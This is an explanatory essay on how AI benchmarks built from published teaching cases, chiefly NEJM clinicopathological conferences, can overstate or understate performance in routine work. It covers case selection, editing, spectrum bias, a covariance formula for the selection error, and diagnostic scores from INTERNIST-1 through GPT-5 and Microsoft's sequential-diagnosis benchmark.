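# How testing AI on published teaching cases can overstate its performance in routine work

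## How published cases become tests of AI

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and often with people. Good tasks are slow and expensive to write, so many benchmarks consist of cases that people had already published for other purposes, such as diagnostic puzzles from medical journals, hacking exercises, mathematics and programming competition problems, and software bugs that programmers have fixed. People published those cases because they were instructive or had a definite answer. Routine cases, meaning all the inputs a system would receive in use, also include dull, ambiguous and unsolvable ones. Selection is any step that makes some routine cases more likely than others to appear in a test. It can make a system's score higher or lower than it would be in ordinary work.

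### From a patient to a score

In 1969 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed Case 30-1969, about a woman over 55 with jaundice, a swollen abdomen, an enlarged liver and a sharp chest pain that worsened when she breathed. It was part of a series of clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, in which an expert reasons from a patient's history towards a diagnosis that a pathologist then reveals. In May 1981 a user typed the case into INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program from the University of Pittsburgh. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) printed the transcript in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. A case like this loses some information at each step between the patient and the program.

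1. Doctors see the patient and decide what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. The published case keeps the results. Most of the deciding drops out, and so does anything that nobody thought to check.
2. A pathologist confirms the diagnosis from an autopsy, a biopsy or an operation. Patients who get better without an explanation seldom reach this point, nor do those whose illness leaves no visible trace in the tissues. Niebyl (1967), in *An analysis of diagnostic reasoning in clinico-pathological conferences*, a Yale medical thesis, went through the hospital's conferences from 1922, 1942 and 1962 and found a demonstrable anatomical lesion in 96 to 99 percent of them.
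3. Editors choose the case, and the unremarkable patients disappear. According to Proto (2022), the hospital's magazine, the current editor and his five deputies meet once a week to pick one, and every case has to offer "a fundamentally significant educational opportunity". The magazine mentions a single conference that ended without a diagnosis, and describes it as a rare instance.
4. Someone writes the case up. Editing, in the sense of changes between the raw record and the published version, removes findings that the writers consider irrelevant. The write-up can also add a hint. Niebyl pointed out that the expert at a conference knows that the patient has died or had surgery, which the doctors at the bedside could not have known.
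5. Researchers turn the text into a test item. INTERNIST-1 accepted only its own vocabulary of about 3,550 findings, so the woman's illness became a list of 50 findings present and 15 absent. The program had no way to represent time, and the order in which her symptoms appeared was gone. When it asked whether her blood cholesterol was low, the user could only reply that no value was available. A doctor on the ward could have ordered the test.
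6. The researchers compare the output with the reference answer, which is the answer the test counts as correct. A page of reasoning becomes a hit or a miss.

Language models read ordinary prose, so they don't need the special vocabulary, but published cases otherwise become tests in much the same way. Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023), in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, pasted each conference into GPT-4 up to the point where the expert begins to respond. They asked for a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the diseases that could explain the findings. Of the 80 conferences, they excluded four that were not diagnostic dilemmas and six that were too long for a single chat.

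Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, built a much larger benchmark, CPC-Bench, from the same series. For its main diagnostic task, they took the 409 conferences published between January 2015 and February 2025 and kept the 377 that had a section headed "Differential Diagnosis". The tested model receives the "Presentation of Case" section and lists possible diagnoses, and a second AI model decides whether the published diagnosis is among them. The second model agreed with physicians' scoring 86 percent of the time. Both teams therefore chose their cases from material that the journal's editors had already selected.

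### Four supplies of ready-made cases

The conferences began as a way to teach. Walter Cannon, a Harvard medical student in the 1890s, sat through four-hour lectures while his roommate at the law school argued over real cases, and he urged his teachers to use cases too. Richard Cabot, a physician at Massachusetts General, took up the idea. In 1910 he and the hospital's pathologist began presenting the histories of patients who had died and challenging a colleague to name the disease before the audience heard the autopsy result. Autopsy was then the only way to make a definitive diagnosis (Russell Museum, 2025). Cabot mailed the cases to about 800 subscribers from 1915, and in 1923 the journal that later became the *New England Journal of Medicine* began publishing them.

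The pathologist's diagnosis gives people who build diagnostic software a way to judge whether its answers are right. *Digital Futures Past*, a 2019 history of computing in medicine, describes how early developers struggled to make that judgment because medical experts often disagreed with each other. A conference provides an answer that doesn't depend on those experts agreeing. It also includes two sets of human results, from the doctors who treated the patient and from the expert who discussed the case.

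Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges are computer security exercises used for competition and training. The organiser plants a weakness in a program or server and hides a string of text, the flag, behind it. A player who submits the flag has shown that they found and used the weakness. Scoring only requires checking whether the submitted string matches the flag, and the scoreboards of past events show how many human teams solved each challenge.

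Contest problems are written to rank students and programmers. The setters have a solution before the contest starts and intend each problem to be solvable in the time allowed. Numerical answers and computer programs are easy to check automatically, though written proofs need a grader. Medal thresholds and contestants' ratings provide a human baseline from people who took the same test.

Curated bug datasets grew out of research on tools that automatically locate or repair software faults. Researchers search the history of open-source projects for bugs with a known fix, often a pull request, which is a proposed code change that the project's maintainers may accept or refuse. They keep the bugs they can reproduce with an automated test that fails before the fix and passes after it. They then run the same test on an AI's attempted fix, and the share of tasks on which the AI passes is its resolution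 rate. These datasets contain less evidence of human performance than those in the other fields, because each bug has one accepted fix and usually no record of how other programmers would have handled it.

### Conferences as a yardstick for diagnostic computers

Medicine has the longest experience of borrowing cases in this way. In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted published a paper in *Science* on the reasoning behind diagnosis, and it became the founding text of computer-aided diagnosis. Kanjee and colleagues cite it when they trace the use of conferences as tests of diagnostic software back to the 1950s. Ledley and Lusted proposed that a computer could apply Bayes' theorem:

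P(disease | findings) = P(findings | disease) × P(disease) / P(findings)

P(disease) is the frequency of the disease among the patients in question. Conferences distort this frequency because their case mix, the proportions of different kinds of case, differs from that of a hospital ward. Niebyl observed that uncommon disorders may appear in conferences as often as common ones, so the expert cannot rely on probability alone. A program that used accurate frequencies for the ward would be at a disadvantage in the conference, but tuning it to conference cases would make it suspect rare diseases too often on the ward.

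Niebyl's thesis is also an early attempt to measure how unusual the cases were. She wanted to know what kinds of error a computer might prevent, and she chose conferences because the experts had to argue their conclusions in public. She warned that the cases were "not a general selection of human disease". The experts got every major diagnosis right in 71 percent of the 1922 conferences, but in only 41 percent of those in 1942 and 42 percent of those in 1962. She compared these results with a Danish study of 1,000 autopsies, in which the clinical diagnosis had been correct in 79.7 percent, and an American study of 1,106, in which it had been wrong in 6 percent. She concluded that the conference cases were harder than the average autopsy case. The comparison is rough, because the studies scored diagnoses differently and the doctors in the autopsy studies had met their patients. But the gap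 is large, and selection appears to have lowered the experts' scores here, which suggests that published cases are not always easy ones.

INTERNIST-1 was the first broad diagnostic program to be thoroughly tested on published cases. Its knowledge base held profiles of more than 500 diseases and took 15 person-years to build. Each finding in a profile was rated from 0 to 5 for how strongly it suggested the disease and from 1 to 5 for how often patients with the disease had it. A disease gained points for each finding it explained, up to 80 for one that occurs in no other disease. It lost points for expected findings that the patient did not have and for findings it did not explain. The program settled on the leading disease once it was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor.

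Miller and colleagues chose conferences for their trial because these were diagnostically challenging and detailed enough for a computer to analyse. They took the cases from 1969, a year they had not used while developing INTERNIST-1. They read the final diagnoses of 42 cases and rejected every case with a major diagnosis missing from the knowledge base, which left 19. They reasoned that the program could not name a disease it had no profile for, and that the missing diseases were neither rarer nor more complex than the rest. This was a reasonable way to test the method, but a doctor cannot screen patients by their final diagnoses, and 23 of the 42 cases involved at least one major disease that the program could not have named.

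| Result on 43 major diagnoses in 19 cases | INTERNIST-1 | Treating doctors | Conference experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diseases named that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program came close to the treating doctors and fell well short of the experts. A few months after the series began, an editorial in the same journal argued that failed diagnoses teach far more than brilliant successes. If the series followed that principle, it probably includes a disproportionate number of cases that the treating doctors got wrong, and their score of 28 correct diagnoses out of 43 would then understate how well they usually do.

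Miller and colleagues wrote that conferences should not be used to validate a program for clinical use, and that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for the clinic. They said the next step, after further refinement, was a prospective trial comparing it with clinicians on accuracy, cost-effectiveness and danger to patients.

Later evaluations relied less on conference cases. Waxman and Worley (1990), in *Computer-Assisted Adult Medical Diagnosis*, tested a program called Meditel both on conference cases and on consecutive hospital admissions with undiagnosed illnesses, and reported that its list included the correct diagnosis in 80 to 90 percent of cases. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (Berner and colleagues, 1994) compared Meditel with its rivals Dxplain, Iliad and QMR, using 105 summaries of diagnostically challenging cases that ten expert clinicians wrote from actual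 patients. The programs' rates of correct diagnosis ranged from 52 to 71 percent, so Meditel did worse than in the earlier evaluation. Differences in scoring or data entry may explain part of the drop, but a buyer who had read only the first study would have had a quite different impression of the program from one who had read only the second.

The summaries in the 1994 comparison described real patients, but they were still not representative, because experts had picked the cases for difficulty and written them up. In an editorial, *Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance* (2002), Randolph Miller, first author on the INTERNIST-1 trial, wrote that evaluators use published case conferences because a laboratory test, biopsy or autopsy has established the answer independently of anyone's opinion. He added that such studies by definition cannot test a system on the "front lines"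 of care. To test systems there, he wanted them evaluated when a doctor truly needs help and no definitive answer exists yet, with the patients followed until one emerges.

### What a score is about

INTERNIST-1 named 25 of the 43 major diagnoses in 19 conference cases, or 58 percent. That is a fact about those 19 cases, that way of entering them and that scoring rule. The statement that it would name 58 percent of the diagnoses on a general medical ward needs a further premise: either the ward's cases resemble the test cases in everything that affects the result, or someone knows how they differ and can correct for it. This step can fail even when the system has never seen the answers. (Memorisation, where a model scores well because the case and its answer were in its training data, is a separate problem.)

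One problem is the choice of cases. Epidemiologists call it spectrum bias when a diagnostic test's measured accuracy is off because the patients studied differ from those the test will be used on. Niebyl's figures suggest how much conference patients can differ from others.

The write-up can mislead even if the choice of patients was sound. Buckley and colleagues call the conferences "highly curated and information dense", which suggests that the write-up helps the reader. Yet Arjun Manrai, the team's senior member, told Caruso in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case* that they are "filled with distractions and red herrings". Both descriptions can be true, since a good puzzle needs both clues and false trails. Researchers would need to measure which of the two matters more for a given AI system.

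The scoring method can also change the result, even when the cases and text stay the same. INTERNIST-1's score drops from 58 percent to 40 percent if only definite diagnoses count. If wrong diagnoses count as errors along with missed ones, it made 29 errors and the treating doctors made 28. Naming the disease was not the experts' main task, which further weakens their scores as a human baseline. Benjamin Castleman, who edited the series in the 1960s, wrote in 1960 that a logical and instructive analysis mattered more than the correct diagnosis, a remark quoted in Massachusetts General Hospital's *History of the MGH Case Records*. He added that "it doesn't matter if the answer is wrong" when the answer was almost unattainable and the expert had dealt well with the practical problems.

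## The arithmetic of selection

The effect of selection on a test score depends on two probabilities for each routine case: p, the chance that the system gets the case right, and s, the chance that the case is included in the test. E[ ] stands for the average over all routine cases, so E[p] is the system's success rate in ordinary work. The expected test score is instead the average of p weighted by s, which can differ from E[p].

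### The error in a score

1. Out of N routine cases, the number expected to reach the test is N × E[s].
2. A case adds a right answer to the test only if it gets in and the system then solves it. The chance of both is p × s, so the expected number of right answers is N × E[ps].
3. Dividing right answers by cases gives the test score: E[ps] / E[s].
4. Subtracting the routine success rate gives the error: E[ps] / E[s] − E[p], which is the same as (E[ps] − E[p] × E[s]) / E[s].
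5. The top line of that fraction is the definition of the covariance of p and s. So the error is **Cov(p, s) / E[s]**.

The covariance is positive when the cases more likely to enter the test are also, on the whole, the ones the system handles better. Only then does selection inflate the score. If editors prefer cases that defeat the system, the covariance is negative and the test understates routine performance. If the system does equally well on every kind of case, the covariance is zero and even very lopsided selection does no harm. (Step 2 assumes that the people choosing cases did not know how this particular system had done on them. The result is also the score that a large test would settle on, and a test of ten cases will scatter around it.)

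The expected error does not depend on N, the number of cases. A benchmark of 10,000 cases chosen in a skewed way has the same expected error as one of 100 cases chosen the same way, although the larger benchmark's score will look more precise.

The covariance can also be written as a product, which helps in judging how large the error might be:

error = correlation of p and s × spread of p × (spread of s / average of s)

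Spread here means standard deviation. The last factor measures how uneven the selection is. It is large when a few cases have a real chance of publication and most have none, as with a hospital conference series that publishes one case a week. When selection is that uneven, even a weak correlation can shift a score by several points.

The formula gives the direction of the error more readily than its size, because nobody has measured p for the cases left out of the test. Suppose a journal prints 10 of a hospital's 1,000 cases and an AI solves 8 of them. Those results are consistent with the AI solving anywhere from 8 to 998 of the full thousand. Narrowing that range requires either data on the other 990 cases or a good argument that they resemble the ten.

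### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital sees 1,000 routine cases, of which 600 are plain, 300 are ambiguous and 100 are rare diseases that a laboratory eventually confirms. An AI gets 90 percent of the plain cases right, 40 percent of the ambiguous ones and 80 percent of the rare ones. A doctor gets 92, 45 and 20 percent. Overall, the AI gets 740 of the routine cases right (74 percent) and the doctor gets 707 (70.7 percent).

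Suppose a journal publishes a tenth of the rare cases and no others. For the AI, E[s] is 0.01 and E[ps] is 0.008, so the covariance is 0.008 − 0.74 × 0.01 = 0.0006. Dividing by E[s] gives an error of 6 points, and the AI scores 80 percent on the test. The correlation between p and s is only about 0.09. For the doctor, the same calculation gives an error of minus 50.7 points and a test score of 20 percent.

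| Cases in the test | AI | Doctor | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 routine cases | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| A tenth of the rare cases, plus 1% of the others | 77% | 47% | 30 |
| Rare cases only | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Ambiguous cases only | 40% | 45% | −5 |
| Plain cases only | 90% | 92% | −2 |

With rare cases only, the AI's score is 6 points too high, an error that many buyers would forgive. Its lead over the doctor has gone from about 3 points to 60. The error in a lead follows the same formula, with the difference between the two success rates in place of p:

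error in the lead = Cov(p of AI − p of doctor, s) / E[s]

A test can therefore inflate the AI's score without inflating its lead over doctors, or the reverse. If selection lowers both scores by 20 points, the lead is still correct but both scores are too low. In the example, selection distorts the doctor's score more than the AI's. The published cases are hard for the doctor and slightly easier than average for the AI, so calling them "hard cases" makes little sense without saying for whom. Selection may have lowered a real human baseline in the case of Niebyl's conference experts, who did worse than the doctors in ordinary autopsy series.

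The second row of the table describes a milder kind of selection, in which every case has some chance of publication and a rare case is ten times as likely to be published as a common one. The AI's score is off by less than 3 points, but its lead is still about nine times too large.

The doctor is better than the AI on both plain and ambiguous cases, which together make up 900 of the 1,000. The AI's small overall lead comes entirely from the rare diseases, so it depends on how common they are. If they make up a fraction r of the hospital's cases, and there are still two plain cases for every ambiguous one, the AI leads by 63r − 3 points. That lead is zero when r is about 4.8 percent. In a hospital where one patient in fifty has a rare disease, the doctor would be ahead overall, but the AI would still score 80 to the doctor's 20 on a test drawn from the rare cases.

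### Case mix and editing

So far the AI has been reading the same material in the test as in the hospital. In practice somebody has usually rewritten the case. Let q be the chance that the system solves the published version, and keep p for the raw record. The test score becomes E[qs] / E[s]. Adding and subtracting E[ps] / E[s] splits the total error in two:

test score − routine success rate = Cov(p, s) / E[s] + E[(q − p)s] / E[s]

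The first term is case mix, the same quantity as before. The second term, editing, is the average change in the system's success rate when its input is the published version of a selected case instead of the raw one.

Suppose, to continue the invented example, that the write-ups of the rare cases leave out pages of normal results, and that this raises the AI's score from 80 to 88 percent. The test then overstates its routine performance by 14 points, 6 from case mix and 8 from editing. If the write-ups instead contained misleading details that lowered the score from 80 to 74 percent, the two errors would cancel and the test would give the right figure by chance, but it might not do so for another model.

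Editing the cases also affects the scores of doctors who take the test, so it inflates the AI's lead only if the AI gains more from it than the doctors do. If tidier write-ups raise the AI's score from 80 to 88 percent and a doctor's from 20 to 35, the AI's lead shrinks from 60 points to 53.

Measuring the two terms requires different experiments. Researchers can measure the effect of editing by giving a system both the raw and published versions of the same cases. To measure the effect of case mix, they need unpublished raw cases and a way to establish the correct answers. Reweighting a test to match the proportions of routine work adjusts only for case mix, and it cannot add kinds of cases that are never published. Memorisation complicates the first experiment, because a model that has seen the published version in training will do better on it for reasons unrelated to the editing.

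Editing all 1,000 cases first and then selecting from them would give a slightly different split if editing helps some kinds of case more than others. Selecting first, as above, is the practical order because unpublished cases have no published version to test.

### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Researchers who evaluate blood tests and scans have studied the case-mix term since the 1970s. They use two success rates, sensitivity (the share of people with a disease whom the test correctly flags) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears). Sensitivity is the average of p over the sick, and specificity is the average over the well, so selection can distort each separately.

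In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein observed that studies covering too narrow a range of sick or well people could misrepresent how a test performs in practice (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*). Later writers coined the phrase "spectrum bias" from Ransohoff and Feinstein's discussion of the patient spectrum. Usher-Smith and her co-authors prefer "spectrum effect" because a test's performance really does differ between groups of patients, and the error lies in applying one group's figure to another.

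One of the 1978 paper's examples was carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a substance that bowel tumours release into the blood. Phil Gold, who discovered CEA, recounts its history with Goldenberg in their review, *The Carcinoembryonic Antigen (CEA)*. A blood test for CEA appeared in 1969, and the first results, from patients with established colon cancer, were exciting. Despite warnings, word spread that the definitive test for bowel cancer had arrived. Larger studies then found that the test missed many early cancers and was positive in some people with other cancers or no cancer. The first studies had included hardly any early cancers, which are the ones a screening test most needs to find.

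The mechanism is easiest to see for a disease that doctors define by a cut-off, such as diabetes and blood sugar. Every measurement contains some error, which won't change the result for a person whose true level is far from the cut-off but may change it for someone close to it. A study that recruits only obviously sick and obviously healthy people leaves out those near the cut-off, where the test makes most of its mistakes. In the terms used above, both p and s are high at the extremes.

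Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how this could affect a decision. A family doctor reads about a new test for bacterial infection. One study compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found sensitivity and specificity of 97 percent each. Another, in the general population, found sensitivity of 72 percent and specificity of 92 percent. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 of the doctor's patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection. On the first study's figures, the test would flag 97 of them and 27 patients without one, so a positive result would be right 78 percent of the time. On the second study's figures, it would flag 72 patients with a bacterial infection and 72 without, so a positive result would be right 50 percent of the time.

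Real differences can be smaller, and they can affect sensitivity and specificity unequally. Emergency doctors use a blood test for a heart hormone, BNP, to decide whether a breathless patient has heart failure. In one large study, the test had a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 76 percent, but the treating doctors had been seriously unsure about only a quarter of the patients. Among such patients, for whom a doctor would want the test's help, sensitivity was 88 percent and specificity was 55 percent. False alarms among patients without heart failure therefore almost doubled, from 24 to 45 percent.

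Adding sick patients to a study does not by itself change sensitivity, as long as they are as ill as the others. In practice, the frequency and severity of a disease often change together, because specialists see more cases and more severe ones. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier studies). In about a third of them, sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with how common the disease was.

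### How much clear-cut cases inflate accuracy

Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues in 1999, and Anne Rutjes and colleagues in 2006, tried to measure this effect across many kinds of medical test. Both teams collected published meta-analyses and checked whether studies with a given design flaw reported higher accuracy than other studies of the same test.

Each team measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. For a test with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity, those odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the ratio is 16. Each team then calculated a relative ratio by dividing the odds ratio in studies with a given flaw by the odds ratio in the others. A relative ratio above 1 means that studies with the flaw reported higher accuracy. The last column of the table converts each relative ratio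 into the sensitivity and specificity that a study with the flaw would report for a test whose true values are both 80 percent, assuming the flaw raises or lowers the two equally.

| Design of the study | Relative odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | An 80% test would appear as |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients and a separate control group (Lijmer) | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 87% |
| Severe cases and healthy controls (Rutjes) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) | 90% |
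| Patients not enrolled consecutively (Rutjes) | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) | 83% |
| Data collected in retrospect (Rutjes) | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) | 83% |
| Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test (Rutjes) | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) | 74% |

For a test of this quality, an odds ratio of three corresponds to a difference of about 7 percentage points on each measure. That is enough to mislead a buyer, but not nearly enough to make a useless test look excellent.

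The 4.9 figure deserves much less weight than the 3.0. It rests on five studies in two meta-analyses, and its confidence interval runs from a moderate understatement of accuracy to a very large overstatement. The two meta-analyses also had different results, with severe inflation for a laboratory test for one class of bacterial infection and much less for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

The last row shows selection having the opposite effect. Rutjes and her colleagues suggested that patients who almost certainly have a disease may skip the test and go straight to treatment, while those who almost certainly don't have it never get a referral, leaving the doubtful cases in the study. They similarly suggested why earlier research had disagreed about the effect of non-consecutive enrolment. Some investigators leave out complicated patients, which raises accuracy, while others leave out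 clear-cut ones because confirming the diagnosis would be costly or invasive, which lowers it.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to bias for radiologists, points out that a flaw that pushes sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions can leave the relative ratio close to 1, so both teams could have missed real effects. A further analysis modelled sensitivity and specificity separately in 705 studies, exactly as many as the two earlier collections combined. The effect of using separate sick and healthy groups was no longer statistically significant, and it varied widely between types of test. The only flaw still clearly associated with higher accuracy was using different methods to confirm the diagnosis in different patients.

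That result is evidence against any single figure for the size of spectrum bias, but weaker evidence against the effect's existence, since averaging over tests that respond differently can hide a strong effect in some of them. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013), which searched the literature up to October 2011, found consistent evidence that using separate sick and healthy groups affects measured accuracy, as does the severity of disease. The effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity, the reverse of the pattern with BNP. Nobody could use the 3.0 from 1999 to correct the score of a new blood test, let alone that of an AI tested on hospital conferences.

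### Changing the mix in AI benchmarks

At least one study has directly measured how case mix can affect language models' scores. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), researchers labelled the questions in 54 benchmarks by subject, required skill and other features, and ran 15 openly downloadable models on a large sample of them. They then used four methods to assemble tests of 1,000 questions, building 100 tests with each. One method drew questions at random, one balanced the subjects, and two copied the subject mix of well-known general benchmarks. The models and the pool of questions stayed the same, so only the mix changed.

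The average model's score moved by 3.4 points between methods in English and by 5 points in Korean. The largest shifts were 5 and 7 points. These shifts are small compared with the one in the invented example, and the formula suggests why. All four methods drew on many subjects, so none was very selective. Every question had also already been selected for a benchmark, and the experiment did not cover dull or unsolvable inputs that never became questions.

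Comparisons between models were less stable. Nearly 30 percent of model pairs reversed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. Among pairs whose overall English scores were within 5 points, the typical gap was 1.2 points overall but 4.7 points within a subject. A shift that hardly matters for a model's own score can therefore change which of two models appears better.

Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, found a more extreme reversal with a tool that searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for questions relevant to a stated use. Models that ranked first on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could rank nearly last on questions about the same religion that asked them to complete a passage. The form of the question changed along with its content, so the result mixes the two terms. The tool also found far fewer programming tasks in Go than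 in Python. A Go task has a very small s in a general programming score, and a company that writes mostly in Go would learn little about its own work from that score.

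## Cases chosen for their lesson: hospital case conferences

A doctor at Massachusetts General Hospital can generally propose a patient for a clinicopathological conference only once the patient has a diagnosis. The application form, *Proposal for NEJM CPC (Case Records of MGH)*, lists the diagnosis straight after the patient's name and record number. The doctor then enters the diagnostic tests and the "major teaching points of the case", and ticks boxes for novel features such as a rare or emerging disease, a new diagnostic tool or a new treatment. The doctor must also mention any legal or confidentiality problem that might prevent publication. According to Proto, some ideas arrive unprompted and the editor occasionally requests others on topical subjects. Ten of the cases published in 2020 were about Covid-19.

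Few of the patients a doctor sees in a week would suit this form. Someone with chest pain and a healthy heart has no disease to enter. Someone with an ordinary sore throat has a diagnosis, but the case teaches little and isn't novel. If nobody ever explains a patient's illness, the diagnosis box stays empty. The one undiagnosed case that Proto describes was also exceptional because the disease turned out to be new to medicine. The patient had too many red blood cells and failing kidneys, and doctors at two other centres recognised the combination when they read about it. Ten years later, researchers had identified 34 people with the disease.

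Doctors at a typical conference present a rare case, according to Harvard Medical School's *Mass Eye and Ear Hosts New England Journal of Medicine Clinicalpathological Conference*. The cases may also have become more unusual over time. By the time Nancy Lee Harris became editor in 2002, laboratory tests and scans had made straightforward conditions much easier to spot. Many of the remaining mysteries were what doctors call zebras, conditions so rare that few doctors will ever see one. Harris responded by adding cases about treatment. AI researchers want diagnostic puzzles, so they tend to remove those cases and keep the mysteries. Some familiar illnesses remain. One benchmark built from the series includes Covid-19 pneumonia, as well as a newborn whose low blood sugar was caused by a tumour.

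### Scores from GPT-4 to GPT-5

In 2023, Kanjee and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 case conferences. It ranked the correct diagnosis first in 27 (39 percent) and included it somewhere in its list in 45 (64 percent), with lists averaging nine diagnoses. The 64 percent figure was about level with older diagnostic software. In a 2022 evaluation on conference cases, two such programs were judged useful in 58 to 68 percent, although "useful" is a looser standard than naming the disease.

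GPT-4's score rises from 64 to 73 percent if a very close diagnosis counts as well as an exact one. In one near miss, an infection with *Listeria* bacteria had inflamed the patient's heart muscle. GPT-4 offered ten possible explanations, including several other kinds of heart inflammation but not *Listeria*.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used the looser rule to compare GPT-4 with o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. On the same 70 conferences, o1-preview scored 88.6 percent and GPT-4 scored 72.9 percent. This is better evidence of progress than most comparisons between models because the cases and scoring rule were the same. However, all 70 cases had been published before o1-preview's training data ended. On a larger set of 143 conferences from 2021 to September 2024, o1-preview listed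 the right diagnosis in 78.3 percent of cases and ranked it first in 52 percent.

OpenAI's next major reasoning model, o3, scored higher again. In *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, the first version of their CPC-Bench paper, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) found that o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 conferences and in its top ten in 84 percent. The top-ten figure was 78 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69 percent for Anthropic's Claude 4.0 Sonnet and 58 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1. These scores depend heavily on the written narrative. When the team gave o3 only the images and tables from 356 of the cases, it ranked the correct diagnosis in its top ten in 40 percent of them.

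For a human baseline, Buckley and colleagues cited an earlier study in which 20 internal medicine physicians worked through 302 conferences with unrestricted electronic search. The physicians ranked the right diagnosis first in 24 percent of cases and included it in their top ten in 45 percent.

Results from 2026 look much like those for o3. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 conferences, running each case 20 times. GPT-5 listed the right diagnosis in 75.5 percent of runs without extended reasoning and in up to 82.5 percent with it. With reasoning, it ranked the diagnosis first in about 58 percent of runs. Gemini 3 Flash listed it in 76.6 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 70.5 percent. These results don't establish that progress has stalled, because a set of 61 cases leaves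 a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

| Who took the test | Conferences | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis listed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70 | 39% | 64% | Kanjee and colleagues |
| o1-preview | 143 | 52% | 78% | Brodeur and colleagues |
| o3 | 377 | 60% | 84% | Buckley and colleagues |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 61 | 58% | 82% | Lopez and colleagues |
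| 20 physicians with free search | 302 | 24% | 45% | Buckley and colleagues |

These scores don't show how the models would do on ordinary patients, but one small study gives a hint of whether they are too high or too low. The journal runs an online quiz, Case Challenge, in which readers choose among six diagnoses for a forthcoming conference case. In *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, Litwin and Parente (2026) gave 20 of these quizzes to an older Anthropic model. The share of readers who chose the right diagnosis ranged from 9 to 63 percent across the cases. Random guessing would succeed 17 percent of the time, so at least one case misled readers. Claude got about half of the cases right, and did better on those that more than a quarter of readers had solved.

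If models and doctors generally find the same cases difficult, choosing cases that puzzle doctors also lowers a model's score, and scores on conference cases may understate how often the model would be right in routine work. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from 20 cases, all already selected for the series. It also concerns which cases were chosen, not how they were edited.

### Microsoft's simulated consultations

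In most of these tests, the model receives a finished account of the patient's illness. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tested whether an AI could also gather the information. They converted 304 consecutive Case Challenge cases from 2017 to 2025 into the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench).

Each case in SDBench opens with two or three sentences. In one, doctors in Argentina are evaluating a 52-year-old man with fever and failing lungs. His scans show cloudy patches, and his blood has an unusually high proportion of red cells. The doctor or AI system being tested can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. SDBench allows only one diagnosis, so it is stricter in this respect than a test that accepts a list of ten.

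A separate AI model, the gatekeeper, has the whole case file, including the answer. It reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. It refuses vague requests, so the player has to order a specific test, such as a blood count, rather than "blood work". If the player orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

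Another model, the judge, compares the player's diagnosis with the published one and awards 1 to 5 points. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Microsoft's physicians graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five. They thought the judge had been too strict in four of them.

SDBench also keeps a running total of costs. Each round of questions counts as a doctor's visit and costs $300, and each test costs what a large US health system charged for it in 2023. These charges discourage players from ordering every available test.

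Microsoft built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) for this benchmark. It has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth watches the costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. In the most accurate configuration, several panels work on the case separately, and another panel picks the final diagnosis from their answers.

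One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons that a patient might find in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser and confirmed the diagnosis with a blood test, at a cost of $795.

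| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors (56 cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

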